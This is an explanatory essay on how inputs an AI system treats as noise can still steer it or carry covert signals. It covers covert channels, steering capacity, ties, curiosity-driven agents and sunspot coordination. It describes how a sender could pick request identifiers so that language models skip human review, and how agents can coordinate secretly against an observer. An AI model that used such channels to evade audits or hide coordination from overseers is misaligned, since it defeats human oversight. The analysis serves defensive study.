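# Steering an AI through a channel it treats as noise

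## What a channel is, and what it means to treat one as noise

A channel is any path by which one party's choice can change what another party receives or does. A telephone line is a channel, and so is a shared wall if the neighbours can hear knocking through it. AI systems have many channels. A chatbot receives a user's text, but the software that runs it also receives a random seed, a short number from which a generator computes a long sequence of random-looking numbers. A robot receives camera images along with any static its sensors pick up. A language model in training receives any lists of numbers in its training data. Engineers usually treat inputs like the seed, the static and the lists of numbers as noise, meaning they assume these are random and unrelated to anything that matters for the task.

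Someone may nevertheless control such an input by picking the seed, driving the static or writing the list of numbers. That makes them a sender, who may be able to change what the AI does even though the AI has no reason to use the input. An AI's random-looking outputs might also carry information out. Whether either happens, and to what extent, depends on the difference between what an AI believes about a channel and what the channel does to it. The terms for describing this difference come from computer security and from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

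For example, an imaginary sorting robot photographs each parcel on a conveyor belt and puts it in the left or right bin. It also has a second input, a line of static consisting of ten new bits for each parcel, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lines. The static has nothing to do with where parcels should go.

### Measuring information

The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

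H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a two-headed coin has none. If all 1,024 possible lines of static are equally likely, a line has 10 bits of entropy, the maximum for a source with 1,024 values.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

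I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a wire carries a fair bit but flips it one time in ten. An observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the input before seeing the output and 0.469 bits afterwards, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

This number depends on how the sender uses the wire as well as on the wire itself. A sender who only ever transmits 0 leaves nothing to learn from the output, and the mutual information is zero although the wire has not changed. Capacity removes that dependence by taking the highest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input:

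C = max I(X;Y), over all distributions p(x)

The best input for the flipping wire is a fair coin, which gives a capacity of 0.531 bits per use. Shannon's coding theorem shows that a sender can transmit at any rate below capacity, but at no rate above it, with as few errors as required, by spreading the message over many uses of the wire with a suitable error-correcting code. Ten thousand uses of this wire can therefore carry roughly 5,300 bits almost without error.

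Two further quantities compare probability distributions. Total variation distance, ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. Between a fair coin and the nine-in-ten coin it is 0.4. Relative entropy, also called KL divergence, is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

and measures how much evidence against Q an observation drawn from P supplies on average. One toss of the nine-in-ten coin supplies 0.531 bits of evidence against the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The measure is not symmetric. A toss of a two-headed coin gives 1 bit of evidence against fairness, whereas a fair coin will sooner or later land tails and refute the two-headed hypothesis outright, so in that direction the divergence is infinite. Mutual information is itself a relative entropy: it is the divergence of the joint distribution of X and Y from the distribution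 they would have if they were independent.

By the data-processing inequality, if U affects Y only through X, then I(U;Y) ≤ I(U;X), so no processing of X can add information about U. If a bit goes through the flipping wire and then through a second wire like it, it arrives wrong 18 percent of the time, and the mutual information falls from 0.531 bits after the first wire to 0.320 after the second. In the robot's case, a sender's wish can reach the arm only through the ten bits of static, so the arm's movements can reveal no more about the wish than the static does. If a sensor passed on only the first of the ten bits, no later software could recover the other nine.

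### Covert channels and non-interference

Computer security researchers began studying unintended channels because of a problem with running other people's software. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The program can write a file for the owner to collect later, or encode a few bits in the bill. It can also open and close a file that another of the owner's programs keeps trying to open, sending bits by whether the file is locked. More subtly, it can vary how heavily it uses the processor and the disk, and a second program on the same machine can detect the slowdown. Lampson called paths like this last one, which are "not intended for information transfer at all", "covert channels".

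System load is a noisy signal, since many other programs affect it. Lampson pointed out that the noise does not protect the customer. A program that has any effect on performance, however small, can use a suitable code to send the data reliably. This is Shannon's coding theorem applied to a leak, and the noise only slows the sender down. Lampson's full remedy was to let the customer dictate how the program may use such channels and have the operating system enforce the rule by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk accesses. A less demanding remedy was to accept some leakage and bound the channel's capacity.

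Rules about who may read which file do not solve the problem, because a computer contains sources of information other than the storage those rules guard (Millen 1987). Even the error message that refuses access to a file is one. In a later retrospective, *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalled first meeting the problem just after proving that an experimental operating-system kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, a standard formal policy for keeping classified data from users with lower clearance. The kernel's designer then explained how a high-clearance process could signal to a lower one by using up the disk quota. The policy did not prevent this because it governed access to data and did not count the quota as data.

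The term "covert channel" has broadened since Lampson and, as Millen noted, now includes channels through storage. In the broad sense, a covert channel is a path that carries information though nobody meant it to. The robot's line of static would be a covert channel that runs inwards, from an outside sender to the machine, and the mathematics is the same as for one that runs outwards.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a requirement strict enough to exclude such paths. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second can see. The formal test compares two runs of the machine, one on a sequence of commands the users might type and one on the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every possible sequence, each member of G′ sees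 the same output in both runs. SRI, where they developed the theory, counts it among the most influential theoretical approaches to computer security.

For the robot, non-interference requires that, for each parcel, all 1,024 lines lead to the same bin, or to the same probabilities over bins if the robot moves partly at random. If the robot is deterministic and has no memory, one could check this with 1,024 runs per parcel, one for each line. A robot that remembers earlier lines is much harder to check, because the definition then covers whole histories of lines, and ten parcels in a row allow 2¹⁰⁰ histories, about 10³⁰.

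The requirement may also be too strict. Lecture slides from Purdue University give the example of a stream cipher, which combines a secret message bit with a random key bit using XOR, an operation that gives 0 if the bits agree and 1 if they differ. A user without clearance sees the result. Changing the message changes what that user sees, so non-interference fails, even though the user doesn't know the key and so learns nothing about the message. The cipher does meet a weaker requirement, nondeducibility, which requires only that the user's observations never rule out any secret input. But nondeducibility can be too weak, because the cipher still passes when the key bit is 0 in 99 percent of cases. A user who read the output as the message would then be right 99 times in 100, and the output would leak 0.919 bits about a fair message bit. Non-interference fails if the message has any effect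 on the output, while mutual information measures how much an observer can learn. They give different results for the cipher because the observer lacks the key, and a sender can lack it too.

### Influence, steering and steering capacity

An input has influence on the robot if the robot's action changes when the input changes, whether or not anyone intends the change. Influence is therefore the failure of non-interference. Steering is influence that the sender can direct towards an outcome of the sender's choice. Write X for the line of static, A for the bin the robot picks and S for everything else the robot receives, such as the photograph. The steering capacity of the line is

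C = max I(X;A|S)

where the maximum runs over all ways of choosing the line, including ways that depend on the parcel. With two bins it cannot exceed 1 bit per parcel.

If the robot puts a parcel on the left whenever the line's first bit is 0 and on the right whenever it is 1, the steering capacity is the full 1 bit. If the first bit only changes the odds, so that the parcel goes left 60 percent of the time after a 0 and 40 percent after a 1, the steering capacity is 0.029 bits. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then 0.2, which is how far the sender can move the chance of the left bin. By Lampson's argument about coding, someone who watched the bins over thousands of parcels could read a long message from the sender. But no code can give one particular parcel a chance above 60 percent of going left, which is one reason a capacity figure can mislead.

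The closest published relative of steering capacity is empowerment, which measures an agent's control over its own surroundings. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, defines it as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later. Steering capacity replaces the agent's actions with the sender's line, and the sensors with the robot's choice of bin. *Empowerment* also warns that an empowerment-driven agent would not follow the pattern of actions that attains the capacity. Steering capacity likewise describes what a channel permits, whether or not anyone is using it. The robot that obeys the first bit has a steering capacity of 1 bit even while the wire carries real static and no sender exists.

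Now take a robot whose response to static is an accident of how its makers built it. Of the 1,024 lines, 512 send any parcel left and 512 send it right, in no visible pattern. Swapping one line for another changes the bin about half the time, so the static has plenty of influence. The steering capacity is 1 bit, because anyone with a list of what each line does could choose the bin. A sender without the list can influence the bin but can't steer it. Whichever line they transmit, as far as they can tell, it has an even chance of sending the parcel to the wrong bin, so the mutual information between the bin they want and the bin the parcel reaches is zero.

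The protection is weak because it depends entirely on the sender not knowing which line leads to which bin. If the sender can watch the bins, each trial shows where one line leads, and finding a line for each bin takes three trials on average. Even a sender who can't see the bins can produce some patterns. For example, repeating a line for two parcels guarantees that both land in the same bin, whichever bin that is.

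A theorem in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes the same separation for a person who acts alongside an AI assistant that does not know the person's goal. The paper compares the person's empowerment with goal revelation, which is the mutual information between the goal and the course of events, and with goal attainment, which is the chance that the person would reach each goal if they pursued it. In one example, the person has one of two goals, reaches it 90 percent of the time, and otherwise ends in a failure that looks the same for both. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the two successful outcomes are swapped, so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits because the outcomes are as distinct as before, but attainment drops from 90 percent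 to zero for both goals. Steering depends on which outcome goes with which goal, and mutual information does not measure this.

A sender with a steering capacity of zero cannot reliably get the robot to use the bin of the sender's choice. This follows from a proof by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues that attainment sets a lower bound on goal revelation and capacity sets an upper bound. With two goals and 90 percent attainment, the lower bound is 0.531 bits, so the capacity must be at least that large. But a high capacity does not guarantee control. In another of their examples, an assistant blocks all four of a person's possible goals but lets the person flip any of seven meaningless switches over three steps. The capacity is 9 bits and the goal revelation is zero. An assistant that makes all four goals attainable has a capacity of only 3.70 bits, but a goal revelation of 2 bits, the most that four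 equally likely goals allow. Similarly, if the static altered only the angle at which a parcel lands, the channel from the static to the robot's arm might have a large capacity while the channel to the choice of bin had none.

### Four meanings of "treats it as noise"

An engineer who says the robot treats the static as noise could mean any of four things. The first is that the robot believes the line is irrelevant, meaning it computes the same probabilities for the correct bin whatever the line shows. The second is that the robot's action is invariant and never changes with the line, which is non-interference again. The third is that the robot uses the line like a coin flip, to split evenly the parcels that could go in either bin. The fourth is that the robot cannot predict the line, so it gives all 1,024 possibilities for the next one equal probability.

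These are separate facts. For each of them one can build a robot in which it holds and the other three fail.

| The only one that holds | The robot | Steering capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the line is irrelevant | The "static" is hum from a motor and repeats every eight parcels, so the robot predicts it. Its model gives the hum no bearing on the correct bin. But the wire runs beside the arm's power cable, and a line that starts with 1 jerks the arm to the right. | Above zero |
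| Action never changes with the line | The line counts upwards, one step per parcel, and the robot's model takes the count to be a code for the correct bin. A fault keeps the code from reaching the arm, which follows the photograph alone. | Zero |
| Uses the line as a coin | The lines come from a table of random digits that the robot has in memory. Its model also links the digits to the correct bin, because the dispatch office picks express parcels from the same table. Its program ignores the link and lets the first bit decide whenever the photograph leaves the choice open. | 1 bit on each open parcel |
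| Cannot predict the line | The lines are orders from a foreman. The robot cannot foresee them, and it obeys them. | 1 bit |

Only invariance guarantees that the steering capacity is zero. The robot's belief is about what the line indicates about where parcels should go, and that belief can be correct even while a stray current moves the arm. The line may also be unpredictable to the robot, but the sender doesn't need to predict it because the sender wrote it.

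Using the line as a coin is close to the opposite of protection, because the line can only randomise the robot's choices if it can change them. In the most ordinary case, the robot believes that the static is irrelevant to the correct bin and cannot predict it, and for both reasons uses it to settle open parcels. Three of the four meanings then hold at once, and a sender who knows the rule picks the bin for every open parcel.

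### Two streams that carry a message only together

Suppose the robot has a second ten-bit line of static, and one sender controls both lines. The sender has a ten-bit message, say 1011001110. The sender tosses a fair coin ten times to produce the first line, perhaps 0110101001, then XORs the message with that line, bit by bit, and transmits the result, 1101100111, as the second line.

The first line came from coin tosses, so it is uniformly random and independent of the message. The second line is too, because the XOR of any bit with a fair coin toss is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the bit was. Each line alone therefore has zero mutual information with the message, but the XOR of the two lines gives all ten bits of it. No statistical test on either line alone can detect the message, because each line is truly random and not merely pseudorandom (able to pass every feasible test).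 The message can't be assigned to one line or the other, because the same pairs of lines would have come up with the same probabilities if the sender had tossed coins for the second line and computed the first.

Suppose the robot puts a parcel in the left bin when the first bits of its two lines agree, and in the right bin when they differ. An inspector varies one line while the other carries real static. The bins fill evenly at every setting, so the inspector records a capacity of zero for that line. Testing the other line gives the same result. But a sender who controls both lines can choose the bin every time.

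Steering capacity as defined above accounts for this because it takes the robot's other inputs as given, which for each line include the other line. Given the second line, changing the first bit of the first line changes the bin, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit. The inspector got zero by averaging over the second line. Both figures are correct, but for different senders. A sender who controls one line has full control if they can see the other line, and otherwise has no more control than the sender without the list of responses. The result is consistent with the theorem that the capacities of independent channels add up, because that theorem covers channels with separate inputs and separate sources of noise, while these two lines share a message and a set of coin tosses.

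Researchers on covert channels have met the problem too. Browne (1994), in *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis*, set out a toy system with two secret input bits and three public output bits, which it produces afresh at each tick of a clock. Any single output is 0 or 1 with probability one half, whatever the secret inputs are. Any two outputs show each of their four combinations with probability one quarter, again whatever the inputs. Every channel that uses one or two outputs therefore has zero capacity. The three outputs together do depend on the secret, through their parity alone, that is, through whether the number of 1s is odd or even:

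| Secret inputs | Chance of an odd number of 1s |
|---|---|
| 00 | 11/14 |
| 01 | 5/18 |
| 10 | 3/4 |
| 11 | 7/8 |

If the secret inputs stay the same for long enough, an observer who counts parities can tell which pair they are. The channel's capacity is about 0.29 bits per tick, and a sender reaches it by using only the inputs 01 and 11, whose parities differ most.

Browne drew a practical conclusion about audits by imagining two analysts. One draws up a short list of simple channels that covers all three outputs. The other draws up a longer list of more complicated channels, none of which involves the second output. Every channel on both lists has zero capacity, but only the short list is complete, meaning that its channels together capture all the information that leaves the system. An auditor who certifies each of the robot's inputs separately and then adds up the zeros has examined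 the right inputs but missed the information they carry together.

Browne also proved that, for any number of inputs and outputs, there are systems in which the full set of outputs has nonzero capacity but every smaller set has none. In Browne's construction the hidden capacity shrinks as the system grows. Browne suspected that this was true in general, but the XOR scheme is a counterexample. In that scheme, all the outputs but one are coin tosses, and the last is the XOR of those tosses with a one-bit message. However many outputs there are, the full set carries 1 bit, and leaving out any one of them destroys the message. The full set cannot carry more than 1 bit, because the other outputs reveal nothing without the last one, which is binary and so can add at most 1 bit. The hidden capacity is therefore small in proportion to the number of outputs but need not shrink in absolute terms. For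 example, a robot with fifty one-bit wires can receive an order to use the left bin even if any forty-nine of the wires carry only noise.

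## The argument that noise cannot steer an agent

A simple argument suggests that a sender gains nothing by controlling an input that an agent takes for noise. An agent that chooses by weighing consequences has no use for an input that bears on none of them, so it will act the same way whatever the input shows. The argument has five premises:

1. The agent believes that the input is independent of everything it cares about, whatever its other inputs show.
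2. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the agent thinks it is.
3. Only one action has the highest expected utility.
4. The agent's belief about the input never changes.
5. Nothing but that belief connects the input to the action.

If all five hold, the input's steering capacity is zero.

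### The proof

As before, X is the line of static, S is everything else the agent receives and A is its action. Let W be the state of everything the agent cares about, and u(a, w) the utility of action a when that state is w. An agent that sees the line x and the other inputs s gives action a the expected utility

EU(a | x, s) = Σ P(w | x, s) u(a, w)

where the sum runs over all states w. The agent believes that X is independent of W given S, so P(w | x, s) = P(w | s) and x drops out of the formula. Because the belief never changes, x drops out every time the agent uses the channel, whatever earlier lines have shown. The ranking of the actions is therefore the same for every line. One action stands alone at the top, the agent takes it, and no other path leads from the line to the action. A is then a function of S alone, so H(A|S) = 0. Since I(X;A|S) can never exceed H(A|S), it is zero for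 every way of choosing the line, and so is its maximum, the steering capacity.

Suppose the sorting robot, based on the photograph, assigns an expected utility of 10 to the left bin and 9 to the right. It computes the same two numbers for each of the 1,024 lines, so it always goes left. It would still go left if a line shifted each expected utility by less than 0.5, so the robot need not think the static is perfectly irrelevant.

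The proof holds even if the belief is false. A foreman might be using the wire to warn the robot that the left bin is full, and the robot would still go left. Ignoring the wire protects the robot from hostile senders, but it also keeps the robot from using helpful messages.

The fifth premise concerns the agent's construction, and neural networks can violate it by reacting to inputs they have no reason to use. The argument can also fail for an agent that reasons without error, because the premises about belief and choice are stronger than they look.

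### Ties

Suppose the label on a parcel is torn and both bins have an expected utility of 10. Maximising expected utility then permits any rule for choosing between them, including letting the static decide, which gives the sender 1 bit of control over each such parcel. If one parcel in five is a tie, the steering capacity averages 0.2 bits per parcel. The robot loses no expected utility whichever bin it picks, but the choice may matter a great deal to a thief waiting at the right-hand bin.

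One might object that exact ties hardly ever occur. On a continuous scale, two utilities that both look like 10 will turn out to be 10.0003 and 9.9998, and the argument applies again. Barton (2026), in *(Ab)using Indifference*, proved a similar result for games of communication. Economists had constructed equilibria in which a player acts on private information that doesn't affect payoffs. Barton showed that such equilibria are impossible in general if the players' preferences are private to any realistic degree. Roughly, a player whose tastes differ a little from what the others assume is no longer exactly indifferent, and follows those tastes instead of the signal. But the result can fail if the players' information is even slightly correlated, as it would be if several agents received the same static.

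Ties also arise by design. An instruction to choose at random tells an agent to treat the options as equal, but something still has to determine which ones it picks. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked language models to send about 1 percent of customer requests to a human reviewer, selecting them at random and independently of their content. Each request had a random 128-bit identifier. In one batch of 1,008 requests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol selected 17, all from the 18 whose identifiers fell in the lowest 1 percent of the possible range. The selection rate, 1.7 percent, would by itself look like a reasonable attempt at random selection.

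Ezaki and colleagues pointed out that a sender who knew this rule and could choose the identifiers could therefore avoid review. Taken at face value, those frequencies give the identifier a steering capacity of about 0.85 bits per request, which the selection rate alone would not reveal. The other three models in the audit test rarely selected any requests, so the sender had less to steer, but most requests also went unaudited.

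A designer can remove the influence of ties with a fixed rule, such as "left when equal". This works for parcels but not for audits, where the choice has to be unpredictable. Forbidding the models to use the identifier or any other field also failed, because none of the four then selected any requests. When the researchers added a random number to each request, all four models followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 answers. Whoever controls that number could therefore steer the selection.

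### Evidence that the noise is a message

The proof assumes that the agent's belief never changes. If the agent learns by Bayes' rule, this requires it to be certain, unless every alternative it considers predicts the same data as noise does. An agent that is very confident but not certain can change its mind quickly.

Suppose the robot is 99.9 percent sure that a line is noise, but thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that the wire has started to carry the depot's alarm code, which means that the left bin has jammed. Each bit is certain to match the code if the alarm hypothesis is true, and has a probability of one half of matching if the line is noise, so every matching bit doubles the odds in favour of the alarm. Those odds start at 1 to 999. A single line of ten matching bits multiplies them by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which brings them to 1,024 to 999 and makes the two hypotheses about equally likely.

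Whether the robot changes bins also depends on the stakes. The right bin is still worth 9, and the left bin is worth 10 if there is no jam. If there is a jam, the left bin might be worth 8 if the parcel is only delayed, but it is worth 0 if the parcel is destroyed.

| Matching bits | Probability of an alarm | Left bin, if a jam delays the parcel | Left bin, if a jam destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
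| 0 | 0.1% | 10.00 | 9.99 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 9.94 | 9.69 |
| 7 | 11.4% | 9.77 | 8.86 |
| 10 | 50.6% | 8.99 | 4.94 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 8.00 | 0.01 |

The robot switches to the right-hand bin after ten matching bits if a jam means delay, and after seven if it means destruction. A sender who knows the code can therefore make it switch at will. Real static would match all ten bits about once in 1,024 lines, so the robot will occasionally switch with no sender.

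Making the robot more sceptical gives it little protection. If the rival hypothesis has a prior probability of one in a million, the sender needs about 20 bits to make it as probable as the noise hypothesis. At one in a billion, the sender needs about 30. Imperfect predictions only slow the process. If the rival hypothesis gives each bit a 90 percent chance of matching the code, and the sender makes it match that often, each bit supplies 0.531 bits of evidence on average, as with the nine-in-ten coin, so the sender needs about 19 bits instead of ten.

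A designer could set the prior probability of the rival hypothesis to exactly zero, which no evidence can raise, but then the robot could never discover that the wire had become important. A less drastic remedy is for the robot to distinguish the belief that someone is sending from the belief that the sender is honest. Suppose the robot expects nineteen forgeries for every genuine alarm. Both predict the same bits, so a matching code makes both more probable but leaves their ratio at nineteen to one. After ten matching bits the probability of a genuine alarm is 2.5 percent, and it can never pass 5 percent however long the code runs. The robot stays with the left bin even when a jam would destroy the parcel. The drawback is that it also ignores genuine alarms, unless they come with something a forger cannot copy.

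### Noise that attracts the agent

An agent can also be certain that an input is pure noise and seek it out for that reason. This problem arises with curiosity, a technique for training agents on tasks that offer few rewards. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games, with curiosity as the only reward. Each agent had a model that predicted the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The reward for a step was the surprisal, −log p(next observation | current observation, action), so the agent received the most reward where its predictions were worst. In practice, the model predicted a compressed version of the image, and the researchers used the squared error as the measure of surprise. One version outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 percent of the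 Atari games, although the game score played no part in its training.

The weakness of rewarding surprise is that surprise normally fades as the model learns, but surprise at true randomness does not. Even with a perfect model, the expected surprisal of a random event equals its entropy. A television that showed one of 1,024 equally likely pictures at each press of a button would give the agent a reward of 10 bits per press forever, whereas a corridor would give less with each visit.

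Burda and colleagues had not seen this happen in the games, so they built an environment to provoke it. An agent started in a maze of nine rooms, as far as possible from a goal that paid a reward of 1. Agents trained on the goal reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, but some runs eventually reached the goal consistently, even though the television was always available.

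The first premise fails here because the agent seeks surprise itself. The channel's entropy attracts the agent, and no particular picture directs its actions, so the sender has little to gain by choosing among pictures. A sender who could make a screen random in one room and still in another might lead a curious agent from room to room, although the maze experiment had no such sender.

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber's original formulation of artificial curiosity in 1991 rewarded prediction error directly, and the first proposed remedy for attraction to noise, from the same year, was to reward only errors that shrink over time. Another remedy keeps only the image features that help predict the agent's own actions. This filters out noise the agent can't affect, but it fails if the agent has a remote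 control for a noisy television, because the noise then depends on its actions. Counting visits to each state reliably avoided the television in small grid worlds, but it is not feasible when there are too many states to count. The paper's own method estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the unpredictability that no amount of learning can remove.

*Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) instead trains the agent to represent neighbouring frames as similarly as possible. Random pictures then all drift towards the same average representation, which is easy to predict and so earns no reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to rewarding learning progress, because unlearnable events produce none, but describes robust exploration around such distractions as an open problem. Rewarding progress is the natural defence against pure noise, but it is less convincing against a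 sender, who could hide a pattern in the noise and make it learnable a little at a time, so that the agent keeps making progress.

### Other agents who act on the signal

Two sorting robots each hold half of an order. The order is worth 1 if both halves land in the same bin, left or right, and 0 otherwise. Both robots receive the same line of static. If robot B always goes left, robot A should go left too and ignore the static. But if B goes left when the first bit of the static is 0 and right when it is 1, A does best to follow the same rule. Neither robot can then gain by changing its behaviour on its own, and whoever sets the first bit decides which bin the whole order goes into.

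The static still doesn't affect the order's value in either bin. It matters to A only because it predicts B, and A cares what B does. A doesn't need to be certain that B will follow the bit. Suppose A thinks B will follow it with probability f and will otherwise go left. After a 1, going right succeeds with probability f and going left with probability 1 − f, so A follows the bit whenever f exceeds one half. B can reason the same way about A, and then both follow the bit, as each expected of the other.

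Robert Aumann's theory of correlated equilibrium makes this precise. Chance picks an event and suggests an action to each player. The suggestions form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from their own suggestion while the others obey theirs:

E[hᵢ(fᵢ, f₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[hᵢ(gᵢ, f₋ᵢ)]

Here hᵢ is player i's payoff, fᵢ is the suggestion to player i, f₋ᵢ is the set of suggestions to everyone else, and gᵢ is any other rule that depends only on the suggestion player i received. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, proved that if the players share the same prior beliefs and each always maximises expected payoff given what they know, their actions follow a correlated equilibrium. Rational players can therefore act on an irrelevant signal.

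The signal can even make everyone better off. In the game of chicken, each player either yields or dares. Each gets 6 if both yield and 0 if both dare. Otherwise, the one who dares gets 7 and the one who yields gets 2. Suppose a device picks one of the three outcomes other than double daring, each with probability one third, and privately tells each player what to do. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so yielding brings 4 on average and daring 3.5. A player told to dare knows that the other will yield, so daring brings 7 and yielding 6. Both therefore obey and average 5, compared with 4⅔ in the equilibrium in which they randomise separately.

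Aumann also gave an example in which the signal cannot change what the players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, one action is better for a player whatever the other does, so no equilibrium can include a suggestion to do otherwise. A designer could aim for tasks like this, in which an agent's best action doesn't depend on guesses about other agents. The original argument would then hold, but this would rule out most tasks that require cooperation.

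### Sunspots

Economists studied the same effect in markets. Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, asked whether an economy can respond to a random event that affects no one's preferences or possessions. They called such an event a sunspot, joking about William Stanley Jevons, who had tried to explain business cycles by real sunspots. In their model, everyone is averse to risk, so if everyone agrees on the probabilities and can trade insurance against sunspots, the sunspots cannot change who gets what. If people disagree about the probabilities, sunspots must matter, because people will bet on them. Even when people agree, sunspots can matter if some people are born too late to insure against them, although there is always also an equilibrium in which everyone ignores them.

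*Sunspot Equilibrium* (Shell, 2007) describes sunspots as a device for coordinating people's plans, and says they may play a role in bank runs, where people withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. Governments can sometimes immunise an economy against sunspots, for example with tax rules that fix the current price level in advance. But immunity may cost more than it saves, and if a run is improbable enough, the best banking contract tolerates the risk.

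People can follow a random signal even when they know it doesn't affect their payoffs. *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2017) reports an experiment with 288 students in Berlin. Pairs of students chose numbers from 0 to 100 over 80 rounds, and each student received 200 points minus one fiftieth of the squared distance between the two numbers, so any shared number was as good as any other. Without a signal, every group settled on 50, usually within a few rounds. In another version, both members of a pair saw the same random signal, either 0 or 100. The instructions explained how the computer generated it, and the students answered questions beforehand to ensure they understood that it would not affect their payoffs. Every group ended up choosing the number the signal showed.

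The effect weakened when the students did not share the signal. When each had a private signal and the two agreed 62.5 percent of the time, every group went back to 50. When private signals agreed 90.5 percent of the time, two groups converged on strategies that depended on them, although theory predicts that players should ignore private signals in this game. This mistake cost them about €0.02 on average, since following the signal earned €1.81 if the partner did the same and the best possible response earned €1.83. Private signals also interfered with public ones, as students who saw both chose numbers 31.6 away from 50 on average, compared with 46.7 for those who saw only a public signal. Because the effect is weaker when signals are not shared, a designer can give each agent its own source of noise.

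Ezaki and colleagues tested that remedy on language models. In their group task, four copies of a model decided separately whether to participate, aiming for one third of the group to do so. Copies of GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to participate if their identifier was in the lowest third of the possible range. When each copy had a private identifier, the groups did about as well as if the copies had chosen independently. When all four copies received the same identifier, about 90 percent of the groups were unanimous, against roughly 20 percent expected from independent choices, and the groups' losses were worse than if nobody had ever participated. When the copies were told to choose at random and independently of each other, 61 percent of Sol's groups and 69 percent of Gemini's were still unanimous.

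The copies acted together because they applied the same rule to the same number, without needing to reason about one another. This was not a correlated equilibrium, because any agent could have done better by acting differently from the rest. The private identifiers again helped, because agents that saw both a shared and a private identifier mostly used the private one.

Steering several agents through an arbitrary signal is harder if they interpret it differently. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether language-model agents could agree, without a prior convention, on what a light means in a game about a cat and a dog. Many equated off and on with 0 and 1 and so took "off" to mean the cat. But the agents often failed to agree, even though each tended to defend its own interpretation as the only natural one. A sender can influence every agent in such a group without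 knowing how to steer the group as a whole.

### Sequences that only some players can predict

A signal can also harm an agent that never reacts to it. In a three-player version of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and Player 3 loses 1 whenever all three match. If Players 1 and 2 toss separate fair coins, all three match a quarter of the time whatever Player 3 does, so Player 3 loses 1/4 on average. If Players 1 and 2 share a single coin toss that Player 3 cannot see, they always match each other and Player 3 matches them half the time, which doubles the average loss to 1/2.

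Playing the game repeatedly doesn't by itself provide a shared secret coin. If all three players see and remember every move, Players 1 and 2 have no common information that Player 3 lacks, so given the history their next moves are independent. They need some advantage over Player 3, such as seeing more of the game. Gossner and Tomala (2007), in *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, worked out the most a team can guarantee itself in a class of such games. The team must trade off playing well now against making moves that give it shared secrets for later. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) restated the answer as a maximisation problem that a computer can solve.

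Limited memory can also let the team coordinate on moves that Player 3 cannot predict. Suppose Players 1 and 2 remember the last k rounds and Player 3 remembers the last m. Bavly and Peretz (2019) explain in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* that the pair can play a close approximation of a sequence that repeats every 2k rounds and looks like fresh tosses of a shared coin. If m is less than 2k, Player 3 can see that the pair's moves always match, but each new move looks like noise independent of all the earlier ones. Player 3 might still get around this by using their own moves to record what the pair did earlier.

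Player 3's losses can double because the others can predict it, even if the sequence does not change Player 3's behaviour. The sequence's steering capacity over Player 3 is then zero, as the original argument concludes.

*Online Concealed Correlation and Bounded Rationality* (Neyman and Bavly, 2014) shows that strong players can even coordinate the actions of players weaker than the victim. A player's strength is the complexity of the strategies it can use. The coordination takes place during ordinary play, and the victim, whose strength is intermediate, cannot detect it. The paper also extends the result to games in which a designer sends public signals.

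A bigger memory is an effective defence, but it may have to be much bigger than the pair's. Bavly and Peretz proved that the average mutual information between the moves of Players 1 and 2, given what Player 3 remembers, is at most proportional to k/m. For matching pennies, which has eight combinations of moves, the bound is about 6k/m bits per round when memories are long. If Player 3 relied on this bound alone, keeping the hidden correlation to 0.01 bits would take about 600 times the pair's memory. No fixed ratio is safe in every game. Peretz (2013), in *Correlation through bounded recall strategies*, showed that for any multiple, there is a game in which the pair can deceive an opponent with that many times their memory.

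Memory does not help a player who is limited by computing power. Gossner (1998), in *Repeated games played by cryptographically sophisticated players*, considered players who can talk only in public and perform only feasible computations. He assumed that trapdoor functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert without a secret key. Players can then establish a shared secret in front of everyone, much as two computers agree on an encryption key over an open network, and hold an opponent to the payoff they could impose with a secret coin. Player 3 then loses 1/2 per round despite hearing and remembering every message. A designer who wants to protect Player 3 would have to restrict what the other two can send each other, which is Lampson's confinement problem again.

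## Neural networks that react to inputs they have no reason to use

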